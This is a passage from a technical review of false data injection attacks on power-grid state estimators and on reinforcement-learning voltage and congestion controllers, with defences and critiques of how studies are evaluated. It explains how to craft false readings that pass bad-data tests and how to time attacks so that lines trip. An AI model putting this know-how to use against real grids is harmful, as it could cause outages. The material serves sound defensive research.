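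The attacker also needs H, which Liu and colleagues regarded as a serious obstacle because a grid's configuration changes with maintenance and equipment failures, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Later research has weakened this argument. Xiao and Weng show on six test grids, with 14 to 200 buses, that past readings and the general form of the power flow equations can reveal enough of a grid's structure to produce consistent false data. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) also describes false data built from historical readings without H. However, Xiao and Weng simulated their historical readings, and on a real grid each change of configuration would make part of the history obsolete. A utility has good reason to keep its grid model confidential but would be unwise to rely on that for protection.

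The third assumption is the linear model, which Liu and colleagues noted becomes inaccurate on large grids. In the full AC model, readings depend on products of voltages and on sines and cosines of angles, so z = h(x) + e, where h is nonlinear. Hoque and colleagues ran a full AC estimator on the 14-bus grid with 72 readings and 27 state variables. They point out that an attack calculated from the linear model generally leaves a visible residual in an AC estimator. But an attacker who knows h can pick a consistent false state xₐ and add h(xₐ) − h(x) to the readings, which again leaves every residual unchanged.

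Xiao and Weng explain this geometrically. Only some combinations of readings are physically possible, and these form a curved surface. The residual measures the distance from that surface, so it does not change when the readings move along it. The weakness also exists in the nonlinear model, although the linear model made the proof short. The nonlinear model does make the attack more work, because the errors the attacker must add depend on the true state of the grid at that moment.

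### Protected meters and checks over time

One defense is to secure some meters so that nobody can alter them. Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an undetectable error. A defender must therefore protect at least n meters to rule the attack out, and on the 300-bus grid n is about 300. The readings from the protected meters must also be enough to determine the whole state. In the triangle, where n is 2, any two of the three line meters will do, because if the third is changed, the readings no longer add up. On a large grid this is a lot of hardware to secure, but protecting fewer meters still makes the attack harder.

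Another defense uses information that a single set of readings lacks. Hoque and colleagues compare two checks on the sequence of estimates. One forecasts the next estimate from the recent trend and adds up the forecast errors. It catches sudden changes but, like the battery's residual check in the first section, can miss a slow drift. The other learns from past operation which angles tend to occur together and flags estimates that do not fit, even if they developed gradually.

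On a simulated 118-bus grid, with both checks set to a 5% false alarm rate, the second check caught every attack that moved an angle by 0.05° or more per time step. At 0.02° per step, it caught 48% of attacks and the trend check caught 14%, not much above the false alarm rate. The second check will still pass a false state that resembles an ordinary one.

Monitoring network traffic is a poor substitute for either check. On recorded traffic from real and virtual substations, a traffic-based detector found 87–98% of attacks that changed the pattern of messages but only 11–35% of those that altered the reported values, which travel in messages that otherwise look normal.

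### Changing the grid so that old knowledge fails

In moving-target defence, the operator changes the system so that the attacker no longer knows H. Errors calculated from the old model then do not match the changed system.

Suppose the operator secretly raises the reactance of line A–C in the triangle by 10%, so the same angle difference drives less power through it. The true flows shift slightly, to about 42, 22 and 58 MW, and the first two must now add up to 1.1 times the third. An attacker who still adds 30 MW to the readings on B–C and A–C leaves a mismatch of 3 MW. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 MW, noise alone gives the mismatch a standard deviation of about 1.8 MW. A test with a 1% false alarm rate would catch the attack in only about 18% of single snapshots. The operator could catch it more often by averaging many snapshots or changing the reactance more, but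 larger changes push more power onto lines the operator would not otherwise have chosen.

Transmission operators can make such changes with D-FACTS devices, which adjust a line's reactance. According to *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026), most existing methods choose a single plan of changes for each operating condition, which is a weakness against an attacker who adapts. The paper proposes varied plans instead.

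*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the identities under which the sensors report, without changing the grid itself. The control centre can undo the shuffle, but an attacker who aims at one sensor hits another, so the matched errors arrive scrambled and the residual test may catch them. A reinforcement learning agent decides every three seconds how many and which sensors to shuffle. In simulations on grids of 14, 57 and 118 buses, fewer than 3% of attacks went undetected, and the result was about the same against a learning attacker that observed the defender's settings. The team also tested the method on a hardware-in-the-loop bench, which connects real equipment to a simulated grid, and a shuffle took less than 18 milliseconds on average.

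These are strong results under favourable assumptions. The simulations use the linear measurement model with the signs of the readings removed, rather than the full AC equations. The defence also relies on a secret shared by the sensor network and the control centre. Haider and colleagues found that if an attacker obtains this secret while only a few sensors are being shuffled, more attacks can stay hidden than with no defence.

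Companies that manage many small batteries and solar installations often have no model of the local grid. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which such a company makes small secret changes to the output of some units and sees whether the voltages at others respond as expected. This is a form of the watermark from the previous section, and it can work here because even small units move the voltage on their own local line. The company estimates the size of the normal response from past changes, so it doesn't need a grid model. The method worked in simulations of two test feeders with 13 and 123 buses, including cases where the feeder's layout had changed.

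### Detectors tested on physically admissible disturbances

Many industrial plants have no state estimator and rely on anomaly detectors that learn normal behaviour from past data. Researchers often test these detectors on crude disturbances. Blakely (2026), in *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, set out a stricter test at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, using disturbances that stay within a plant's physical limits. The data consisted of 2.5 billion readings, recorded every 30 seconds over 134 days of operation at a real facility. Blakely expected each of the main types of detector to miss changes that look acceptable one reading at a time but add up to something serious.

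The results came later in the year in Blakely's *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which compared 11 detectors on 143 channels from a test loop that circulates liquid sodium and on a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Blakely inserted nine kinds of disturbance into the recorded data at four levels of severity, and seven of the nine also fitted the simulator. The main results are for the second level, at which values may leave their historical range but stay within the permitted one, so a simple limit alarm would not go off. Blakely allowed each detector a false alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds.

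The table shows the share of altered instants that the best detector in each group flagged. The classical group includes principal component analysis, which learns how channels normally vary together. The neural group consists of an autoencoder and a forecasting network.

| Disturbance | Plant, classical | Plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked channels moved together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
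| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Oscillating flow readings | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Replay | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural detectors did far worse on the plant than in the simulator. The simulated process differs from the plant in many ways besides being simulated, so the study cannot show what caused the drop. The detectors' ranking partly carried over, so a plant owner could use a simulator to draw up a shortlist but not to predict a detection rate.

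Blakely's expectation was right for some detectors. One that measures only how fast readings change did no better than chance when linked channels shifted by a constant amount, because a constant offset does not change the differences between successive readings. It also rated sensors frozen at an extreme value as more normal than healthy ones, because the frozen readings did not fluctuate. Other classical detectors identified both disturbances almost perfectly, so a plant is better off with detectors that measure different things than with several of the same type.

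Moving linked channels together is the study's nearest equivalent of a = H·c, and classical detectors caught it. That result may not carry over to grids. The sodium loop was in steady state in 96% of the periods Blakely labelled, so a detector could learn a narrow range of normal conditions. Demand on a grid changes all day, which leaves much more room for a false state that looks ordinary. "Physically admissible" is also a loose description of these disturbances, because Blakely derived most of the limits from the plant's past readings.

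The rates may also be too favourable because none of the disturbances adapted to the detector, and he tested the detectors on data from the same period they had trained on. The choice of test data affected the results on a different dataset, where Hoque and colleagues' detector scored 0.96 out of 1 when they shuffled the data before splitting it into training and test sets, but 0.88 when they tested it only on later data.

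### Testing a controller placed after the estimator

A controller that takes its input from a state estimator receives x̂ + c, a complete description of a grid in a different condition, rather than the altered readings themselves. In the triangle, this input would show C drawing 140 MW, and the controller might order more generation to supply it. That would be the right response to a real surge in demand, so it makes little sense to look for a remedy only in the controller's policy.

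Many tests add a separate random error to each of the policy's inputs. If these inputs include both angles and the flows calculated from them, the altered values don't match any possible state of the grid, and no estimator would produce them. A better test alters the readings at the meters, runs the estimator and the bad-data test, and gives the policy only what passes. In a simulator without an estimator, the tester can choose a false state and calculate all the inputs from it.

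A limit of a few per cent on the change to each reading is as unsuitable for this attack as for a replay. In the linear model, the residual is the same whether c is 3 or 300. More suitable limits are the number of meters the attacker can reach, what the attacker knows, and how fast the estimate can move before a check over time detects it. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026), which tests a learned state estimator, searches for the largest estimation error that still satisfies the AC power flow equations, the residual threshold at each bus and the grid's operating limits.

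The share of attacks that go undetected is a poor measure of a controller, because an undetected attack may be harmless. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* proposes judging detectors by the trade-off between false alarms and the harm that undetected attacks do. The corresponding measure for a controller would be the worst overload or loss of supply that an attack can cause on the actual grid without raising an alarm, at a stated false alarm rate. Liu and colleagues thought that experienced operators might notice something odd before acting on a false estimate, a safeguard that automatic control lacks.

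The attack also has to stay hidden after the controller acts. In the linear model, a fixed set of errors remains consistent as the flows change, but if the controller switches a line off, H changes and the old errors may show up in the residuals. In the AC model, the attacker has to recalculate the errors whenever the true state changes. A test that computes the false data once and checks the residual only at the first step may therefore report damage that a real attacker could not have caused undetected.

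## Voltage control when measurements are altered by a few per cent

An attacker who makes false readings consistent with one another can shift a grid's estimated state a long way without triggering an alarm. Most research on attacks against learned controllers makes the simpler assumption that the attacker changes each reading by only a few per cent and that the residual test does not detect changes this small. The harm then depends on how strongly the controller reacts to small differences in its input. Voltage control on local networks is a good case for studying this sensitivity because the permitted voltage range extends only a few per cent either side of the target.

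### What a voltage controller does

Manufacturers build appliances for a nominal voltage, and network operators have to keep the supply close to it. Engineers write voltages per unit, as a fraction of the nominal value, and a common permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05. The voltage falls along a line as customers draw power, and it rises when solar panels feed power back in. For a short line, a rough formula for the voltage at the far end is

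v ≈ v₀ − R·P − X·Q

where v₀ is the voltage at the near end, and R and X are the line's resistance and reactance. P is the power that customers draw. Q is reactive power, which motors and similar equipment exchange with the grid in every cycle without using it up. If v₀ = 1.00, R = 0.04 and X = 0.06, an evening demand of P = 1 and Q = 0.33 pulls the voltage down to 0.94. At noon, solar panels may turn P into −1.2, and the voltage rises to about 1.03.

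Operators correct the voltage with several devices. Transformers with tap changers raise or lower it in small steps, capacitor banks supply reactive power when switched on, batteries charge or discharge, and solar inverters supply or absorb reactive power. Volt-VAR control means choosing the settings for all of these devices together. There are a very large number of combinations, and the best one changes with the weather and the load, so researchers have tried using reinforcement learning to choose it.

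Suppose that the only device on the line above is an inverter that supplies 0.1 of reactive power for every 0.01 by which the voltage reading falls below 1.00. In the evening the line settles at 0.963, within the permitted range. If an attacker raises every reading by 5%, the line settles at 0.945, which is too low, but the controller receives a reading of 0.992, which is within the range. The true voltage drops by less than 2% because the false reading drops with it, so the inverter supplies more reactive power and offsets part of the fall. A learned policy may not respond as steadily, and it usually takes in many readings at once.

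### Distorting the command and steering the grid

Chen and colleagues give the attacker two alternative objectives. In simplified notation, with s for the true state, δ for the change to the readings and π for the policy, the attacker can

- distort the action, by choosing δ to make the difference between π(s + δ) and π(s) as large as possible, or
- steer the grid, by choosing δ so that the action π(s + δ) moves the grid towards a harmful state.

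Trying to distort the command and trying to steer the grid can lead to quite different attacks. On the example line, raising the readings by 5% cuts the inverter's output by 0.30, and lowering them by 5% increases it by 0.31. An attacker who only wanted to distort the command would therefore slightly prefer to lower the readings. But this would raise the evening voltage from 0.963 to 0.981, closer to the target than before the attack. An attacker who tries to steer the grid avoids this mistake, but has to know or observe how the grid responds to commands. A test that measures only how far the commands moved can rate a harmless attack as the most serious one.

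Either way, the attacker has to find out which readings to raise and which to lower. A white-box attacker can calculate this from the gradient, the list of slopes that give the effect of each input on the objective. Chen and colleagues estimate the gradient from queries instead. If J is the attacker's objective, the slope for input i is roughly

gᵢ ≈ [J(s + h·eᵢ) − J(s − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where h is a small number and eᵢ changes input i alone. Suppose a policy takes two voltage readings, and the attacker wants to reduce its command. Raising the first reading by 0.001 lowers the command by 0.006, and raising the second by the same amount increases it by 0.002, with the opposite effects when the readings go down. The slopes are −6 and +2. With a limit of 0.05 on each reading, the attacker raises the first and lowers the second, and the command drops by 0.40. Raising both would have lowered it by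 only 0.20.

Deliberately chosen errors add up across a policy's inputs as well as over time. Suppose a linear policy gives 123 readings weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. If every error has the sign that does the most harm, the combined effect is 123 times that of a single error. If the errors are random but the same size, the combined effect is typically √123, or about 11, times that of a single error. A neural network is not linear, but it behaves much like a linear policy when the changes to its inputs are small.

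The method needs two queries for each input, so a single estimate for 123 readings takes 246 queries. With a controller that acts once an hour, that would take more than ten days, and the grid would have changed by then. In practice, the attacker would need a copy of the controller or a simulator to query. Researchers have since used the same kind of estimate against agents on Grid2Op, a simulator for transmission grids.

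### What the threefold difference measures

Chen and colleagues ran their attacks on simulated grids with 6 and 39 buses. They compared the learned controllers with model predictive control, which uses a model of the grid to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Unlike standard reinforcement learning, this method treats limits such as the capacity of a line as explicit constraints.

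The best-known claim from this study is that perturbations within 5% made the learned controller do more than three times worse than model-based control. This claim concerns power flows on lines, not voltages leaving their safe range, and it appears only in the paper's introduction. None of the tables reports such a ratio. The closest results are for the six-bus grid, where the margin to a line's flow limit was 0.09 with model predictive control and 0.03 with the learned controller.

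If the ratio does come from those two numbers, the learned controller kept about a third of the spare capacity that the model-based one did. The smaller margin is a disadvantage, since less has to go wrong before the line overloads. But a margin of 0.03 is still within the limit, so the ratio would not mean that the learned controller exceeded a limit by three times as much.

The 5% limit applies to normalised states, so it can allow a much larger percentage error in one meter's reading than in another's. Before training, engineers usually rescale all inputs to a similar range so that large numbers do not dominate. If voltages from 0.90 to 1.10 per unit are mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 on that scale is 0.01 per unit, or about 1% of the voltage. If line flows from 0 to 200 MW are mapped onto the same scale, a change of 0.05 is 10 MW, which is half of a 20 MW reading.

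The study provides good evidence that an attacker can find damaging perturbations without access to the policy's parameters. It provides weaker evidence about how much worse a learned controller performs than a model-based one, and almost none about voltages.

### A decision process with false observations

The attack calculations above treat each moment separately. But a controller acts over hours or days, and an attacker may accept a small effect now to get a larger one later. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues published a framework that covers the whole sequence of decisions, called a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It is named after the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions.

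In the standard model, the value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that a policy can expect from there on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits this total into the next reward and the value of the next state:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a, p is the probability that the grid then moves to state s′, R is the reward and γ the discount factor. With Zhang and colleagues' set B(s) of permitted false states and the worst possible adversary, the equation becomes

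V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′)]

The false state ŝ appears only as the input to the policy. The minimum means that the adversary always picks the false state with the worst long-term result.

In the standard model, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is at least as good as any other, whatever the starting state. With this small change, the best policy may have to choose at random, and there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. Suppose that the voltage on a line is either low or high each hour, with equal probability. The controller earns 1 for correcting it in the right direction and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. A controller that raises a low voltage and lowers a high one earns 100 in total on average. If the adversary can swap the two readings, the same controller earns nothing.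 A controller that tosses a coin earns 50 on average, whatever the adversary does. Zhang and colleagues' three-state toy problem gives the same three scores.

A controller that ignores the reading and always raises the voltage is also unaffected by the swap. It scores 50.5 if the voltage starts low and 49.5 if it starts high, and these scores are reversed for a controller that always lowers the voltage. The coin-tossing controller has the best guaranteed score, but each fixed controller beats it from one of the starting states, and no policy is best from both. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, so a designer has to decide what to optimise, such as the average score over likely starting states.

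Memory can also help a controller detect false readings. Suppose a 4 MWh battery is half full and charges at 1 MW for an hour. It should then be about 75% full, so a reading of 55% must be wrong. The controller can detect this error if it remembers the earlier charge level and its own command, but not from the latest reading alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) give the mathematical reason in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. If the adversary's behaviour is fixed, the task becomes one in which the controller sees only part of the state, and the best policy for such a task generally depends on the history of observations and actions.

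The demonstration uses a small grid of squares with a target and several traps, where the adversary may report the agent's position as a neighbouring square. The agent looks up its actions in an exact table, so neural network errors don't affect the result. It reaches the target easily when observations are clean, but the adversary can repeatedly steer it into a trap. A policy with a memory of just eight internal states gets almost the full reward under the same attack.

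This framework depends on B(s) but doesn't specify how large it should be. Researchers often pick a round number. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* (2024) derives the set from data instead, treating uncertainty about how much power flows into the network at each point as if it were an attack. It uses conformal prediction, which turns past forecasting errors into a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. For example, if 90 of 100 past forecasts for a solar installation were off by less than 0.3 MW, the 90% range would extend about 0.3 MW either side of the forecast. This is a sensible way to represent ordinary uncertainty, but an attacker has no reason to stay within the range.

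### The 2026 study of adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a controller to harmful perturbations while it learns. Chung and Zhang tested it in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (March 2026) on a standard simulated distribution network with 123 buses. They added 20 solar installations with controllable inverters to the network, which already had capacitor banks, tap changers and batteries. The controller set all these devices once an hour for 24 hours. Its reward subtracted penalties for voltage deviations, device operation and power losses, so scores are always negative and those closer to zero are better.

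The agent learned the function Q(s, a) with a double deep Q-network, a value-based method. Its inputs were the voltage at every bus, the charge of the batteries and the previous settings of the other devices. The study used 15 daily load profiles (ten for training, two for evaluation and three for the final test) and scaled the loads up or down by as much as 20% to add variety.

Both attacks in the study are white-box attacks on the voltage readings. They take the action that the agent itself rates lowest in the current state and look for readings that would make the agent favour it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

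η = δ · sign(∇ₛJ)

Here J is the attacker's objective, η the change to the readings and δ the largest change allowed. Each reading goes up or down by δ, depending on the sign of its slope. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the limit and takes 20 smaller steps of 0.0125. After each step, it recalculates the slopes and pulls back any reading that exceeds the limit. This usually finds a better solution to the attacker's problem, because the slopes of a neural network change as the inputs change.

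Both attacks could alter a measurement by at most 0.1, which is 10% of the nominal voltage on the per-unit scale of the paper's equations. Chung and Zhang chose this limit to challenge the agent without creating unrealistic states. The limit is twice the distance from the target to either edge of the permitted range, so a true voltage of 0.95, at the lower edge, can appear as 1.05, at the upper edge.

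One agent trained on clean data, one on data altered by FGSM attacks and one on data altered by PGD attacks. The attacks began after the first 1,000 of 9,000 training episodes, so that the agents could first learn the normal task, and were then applied with a probability of one half. The table shows the results over 50 test days, or 1,200 hourly decisions. A violation is a bus voltage more than 5% above or below nominal.

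| Trained on | Reward, clean | Reward, FGSM | Reward, PGD | Violations, FGSM | Violations, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 0 | 257 |
| PGD | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 | 0 |

PGD raised the undefended agent's violations from 650 on clean data to 5,437, or from about one every two hours to between four and five every hour. After training with PGD, the agent had no violations under either attack, and PGD reduced its reward by 26% instead of 181%.

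FGSM reduced the undefended agent's reward more than PGD did, although PGD caused almost twice as many violations. This may be partly because the violation count ignores how far each voltage strayed, while the reward also includes losses and wear on the devices. The attacks' reliance on the agent's own estimate of which action is worst may also contribute. By that estimate, PGD did twice as much damage as FGSM, reducing Q by an average of 1.88 compared with 0.93. But FGSM reduced the actual reward more, so the estimate is a poor guide to real harm, and an attack that depends on it may miss the most damaging readings.

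### No visible cost on clean data

PGD training improved the reward on clean data by about 5%, from −7.11 to −6.73, although defences often make a controller worse in normal operation. Chung and Zhang were surprised and suggest that the attacks made the agent explore more of the possible conditions during training.

They may be right, but the agent trained on clean data was also a poor voltage controller. It learned more slowly than the others and still had 650 violations on clean test data. More training or different settings might have improved it as much as the attacks did. The study also reports only one agent of each kind, and two agents trained in the same way can easily differ by 5% through chance. In their 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness, which guards against a lucky or unlucky run.

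Chung and Zhang report the number of violations for the defended agents under attack but not on clean data. In ordinary operation, a better average reward could still include some violations if lower losses or less switching offset them. The number of device operations under attack also matters to an operator, since tap changers and capacitor switches wear out. The agent trained with PGD made 6.2 switches an hour under PGD and 8.7 under FGSM, so some of its success against FGSM came from switching the equipment about 40% more often.

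The comparison also lacked a model-based controller. The results show that training improved this agent, but not whether a network operator would do better with the defended agent or with a conventional optimiser given the same false readings.

### Attacks the agent had not met in training

Chung and Zhang tested each defended agent against the attack it had not trained on, and they describe the result as robustness in previously unseen attack scenarios. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the two attacks, FGSM and PGD, are similar. Both follow the gradient of the same kind of objective, alter the same readings and have the same limit of 0.1, and FGSM is close to a PGD attack with one large step.

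The agent trained with FGSM had no voltage violations under FGSM but 257 under PGD, which searches more thoroughly. The agent trained with PGD had no violations under FGSM, but its reward fell further than under PGD, to −9.16 compared with −8.49. These results only partly match Chung and Zhang's expectation that an agent trained against PGD would also withstand weaker attacks of the same family, such as FGSM.

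Experience with simulated robots suggests that a test with two related attacks can be badly misleading. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary by reinforcement learning. They froze the controller, treated it as part of the environment and rewarded the adversary whenever the controller lost reward. The adversary learns from the results of a whole run, so it doesn't need the controller's gradients or value estimates. The table gives rewards for two of the robots, a one-legged hopper and a running two-legged "cheetah", on clean observations and under the most damaging of six types of attack.

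| Defence during training | Hopper, clean | Hopper, attacked | Cheetah, clean | Cheetah, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 636 | 7,117 | −660 |
| Gradient-based attack | 2,755 | 291 | 5,241 | 447 |
| Smoother policy | 3,705 | 1,076 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Learned adversary, memory and smoother policy | 3,291 | 1,772 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Adversarial training with a fairly weak gradient-based attack made the hopper perform worse under the strongest attack than it did with no defence. With the smoother policy, the hopper lost no reward under the same gradient-based attack, scoring 3,789, but lost 71% of its reward to the learned adversary, so testing with only the gradient-based attack would have made it look robust. Memory alone didn't help the cheetah, which scored −886 under attack, but it did help once the agent had trained against a learned adversary. On clean data, the smoother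 policy halved the cheetah's reward, while the combined defence reduced it by about 13%.

These numbers should not be applied to a power network, because a robot that loses its balance gets no further reward, whereas a feeder with poor voltage keeps operating. The method would transfer easily, though. A tester could train an adversary against Chung and Zhang's agent in the same simulator, which would take more computing time.

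There is reason to expect that such an adversary would find a weakness. As written, Chung and Zhang's algorithm has the agent choose its training actions from the true state, and the attack alters only the next state stored in the replay buffer, the record of past experience from which the agent learns. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, the controller acts on the false reading and learns from the effect on the grid's true state. Zhang and colleagues had tried adding false states to the replay buffer in 2020 and found it unreliable against strong attacks. The voltage agent also lacks both advantages that the theory suggests, because it always takes the action with the highest estimate and does not remember earlier voltages, although it sees the previous device settings.

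A simple attack within the same limit would report 1.00 at every bus all day. With a limit of 0.1, this is possible whenever the true voltages lie between 0.90 and 1.10, and it requires no knowledge of the policy. The readings would then contain no information about the voltage. An agent that still kept every bus within voltage limits would have to be relying on the battery charge, the previous device settings or a choice of settings that happens to suit most days. Its success under PGD may already depend partly on these, much as the controller that always raises the voltage is immune to swapped readings. Comparing the agent with a controller that leaves every device at a fixed setting would help to test this. If the fixed settings also avoided violations, the test days would be too easy to provide much evidence of robustness.

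The study also feeds the altered voltages straight into the agent's input. PGD can raise one bus's reading by 10% and lower its neighbour's by 10%, a difference that a short line would hardly ever produce and that a state estimator with enough spare meters would detect. This overstates what an attacker could do, while the lack of a learned adversary understates it. The two errors may not cancel out, so the zero violations in the table are not a reliable estimate of how the agent would perform on a real network.

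## Transmission-grid agents given corrupted observations

A wrong command on a transmission grid, which carries power over long distances, can cause a blackout, while on a local network it usually leaves customers with poor voltage. The main danger on a transmission grid is an overloaded line. A line that carries too much current heats up, and protective equipment disconnects it before the heat does damage. Its power then moves to other lines and may overload them too. Operators try to prevent this by keeping every line below its limit, which they call congestion management.

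Grid operators often relieve congestion by redispatch, which means telling some generators to produce more and others less. They can also reroute the power. A substation typically has two busbars, the conductors that lines, generators and customers connect to. Moving some connections from one busbar to the other changes the power's paths. Rerouting is cheaper than redispatch, as Zetto, Schäfer and Huang explain in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), but there are too many combinations for people to search by hand. On a test grid with only 14 substations, there are 405 such actions at every step. For a grid with 36 substations, Dogoulis and Cordy use a list of 66,978 actions in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026).

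### Grid2Op and its competitions

Much of the research on learned agents for this task uses Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. Every five simulated minutes, the agent receives an observation that includes demand, generator output, switch states and the loading of each line. Loading is the current as a fraction of the line's limit, so a value above 1 means an overload. The agent picks an action or does nothing, and the simulator calculates the new flows. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a line trips when it is overloaded for more than three steps in a row, or immediately if its loading exceeds 2. An episode ends early if the grid collapses.

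The Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions ran every year from 2019 to 2023 and were based on Grid2Op. A robustness track in 2020 added an opponent that disconnects lines at different times each day, and the organizers told entrants in advance how the opponent works. According to Zetto and colleagues, one of the 2019 entries introduced an activation threshold, which all later solutions adopted. With this threshold, the agent looks for an action only once the loading of some line passes a set level.

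Because of the threshold, the effect of a false reading depends heavily on its timing. Suppose two lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, feed a city. In the evening, line 1 carries 110 MW and line 2 carries 40 MW. An agent with a threshold of 0.95 would switch connections to shift 25 MW to line 2, which brings the loadings to 0.85 and 0.65. If an attacker lowers the reading for line 1 from 1.10 to 0.90, the agent does nothing. Line 1 trips at the fourth overloaded step, and line 2 has to carry all 150 MW. Unless the agent finds another remedy, line 2 trips about 20 minutes later and the city loses its supply.

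The false reading had to last only four steps. The same reduction of 0.20 at night, when line 1 carries 60 MW, would have changed nothing, because the agent would not have acted anyway. Most of an attack spread evenly over the month would therefore have no effect.

### Three ways of falsifying what the agent receives

In 2025, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos tested a learned congestion-management agent on a 14-bus grid in Grid2Op. They altered only its observations. The test covered 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days each. They used three "perturbation agents", programs that decide how to alter the observation:

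- The random agent alters readings without any aim, much as ordinary faults do.
- The gradient-based agent looks for small changes that push the grid agent towards a different action, and estimates the slopes by querying it, as in the attacks on voltage control.
- The RL-trained agent learns by trial and error which alterations reduce the grid agent's reward. It may also set values to zero or to very large numbers.

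A gradient-based attacker chooses the perturbation with the largest effect at the current step, while an RL-trained attacker can learn to wait because its reward depends on the whole episode.

### Measuring robustness and resilience

The evaluation measures the loss of reward, the number of changed actions, the survival time, and the time the agent takes to degrade and recover. For one episode, these can take the following form:

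reward loss = (R₀ − R) / R₀
changed actions per 1,000 steps = (1,000 / T) · Σₜ 1[π(oₜ) ≠ π(sₜ)]
relative survival = T / T₀
time to degrade = t_low − t_start
time to recover = t_back − t_low

R is the total reward and T is the number of steps before a blackout or the end of the episode. R₀ and T₀ are their values in the same scenario with clean data. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the policy π chooses a different action on the false observation oₜ than it would on the true state sₜ, and 0 otherwise. The perturbation starts to reduce the reward at t_start. The reward reaches its lowest point at t_low and is back within some tolerance of its clean value at t_back.

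Reward loss, changed actions and survival measure robustness, or how well the agent performs while the data is wrong. Changed actions also measure stability, which ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers for neural networks. Degradation time and recovery time measure resilience. Suppose the clean reward is 100 per step, a perturbation starts to lower it at step 500, the reward falls to 60 by step 512, and it is back above 95 at step 560. At five minutes per step, the degradation time is one hour and the recovery time is four hours.

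Recovery should be measured separately on a grid because a wrong switching action outlasts the false reading that caused it. Once the data is correct again, the agent still has to recover from an unusual topology. In the 2026 competition, it must also wait three steps before it can act on the same line or substation again.

Each measure can mislead. To count changed actions, the tester must run the policy twice at every step, once on the clean observation and once on the corrupted one, so that both choices are made in the same grid state. Comparing against a separate clean episode would also count differences that arise because the two grids soon end up in different states. The average recovery time leaves out episodes in which the agent never recovers. If three episodes out of ten recover in four hours and seven end in a blackout, the average is still four hours, and a worse attack could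 shorten it by turning slow recoveries into failures. A tester should report the share of episodes that recovered alongside the average.

### A large gap between the attackers

The grid agent mostly kept more than 90% of its reward and survival time under the random and gradient-based agents. Under the RL-trained agent, all three measures that Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos plotted fell below 30%. The number of changed actions tells a less tidy story:

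| Perturbation agent | Changed actions per 1,000 steps | Reward and survival |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.1 to 33.7 | Mostly above 90% |
| Gradient-based | 1.7 | Mostly above 90% |
| RL-trained | 53.4 | Below 30% |

The gradient-based agent changed fewer of the grid agent's actions than random errors did, although it searched for errors that would alter them. An activation threshold could explain this. While the grid agent is idle, a small change to a reading has no effect unless it moves a loading across the threshold, and the neural network's gradient contains no information about the threshold. Another possible reason is that the grid agent picks the highest-scoring action from a list, and a small change can shift every score without changing which action scores highest.

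The RL-trained agent changed actions about 1.6 times as often as the random agent at its highest rate, yet it did far more damage and probably changed fewer actions in total. At the RL-trained agent's rate of 53.4 changes per 1,000 steps, a grid agent that survives less than 30% of a month-long episode, or at most about 2,400 steps, has fewer than 130 actions changed. At the random agent's rate of 33.7 per 1,000, a grid agent that survives 90% of the episode has about 245 changed. A count of changed actions is therefore a poor measure of harm unless the tester also looks at which actions changed and when.

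The small losses under the first two agents are hard to interpret because survival times vary widely between episodes. In the experiments by Zetto and colleagues on a 14-bus grid, one of the better agents survived 7,403 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 1,372. An average over 35 episodes would then have a standard error of about 230 steps, or nearly 3% of a full episode. Running the clean and altered tests on the same scenarios reduces this noise, but a loss of 2% or 3% could still be due to chance.

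Zetto and colleagues also tested an agent that never acts, and it survived 847 steps on average, about 10% of the month. This helps explain the large loss, because an attacker could push survival well below 30% just by keeping a good agent idle, without provoking a single harmful command. Operators would need a second alarm that doesn't depend on the agent's readings if it stopped acting, and a way to stop it if it switched the wrong lines.

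### Better timing or larger changes

Unlike the other attackers, the RL-trained agent could choose when to attack, and it could make changes that they could not. The comparison therefore doesn't show that learning by itself makes an attacker much more dangerous than following gradients does.

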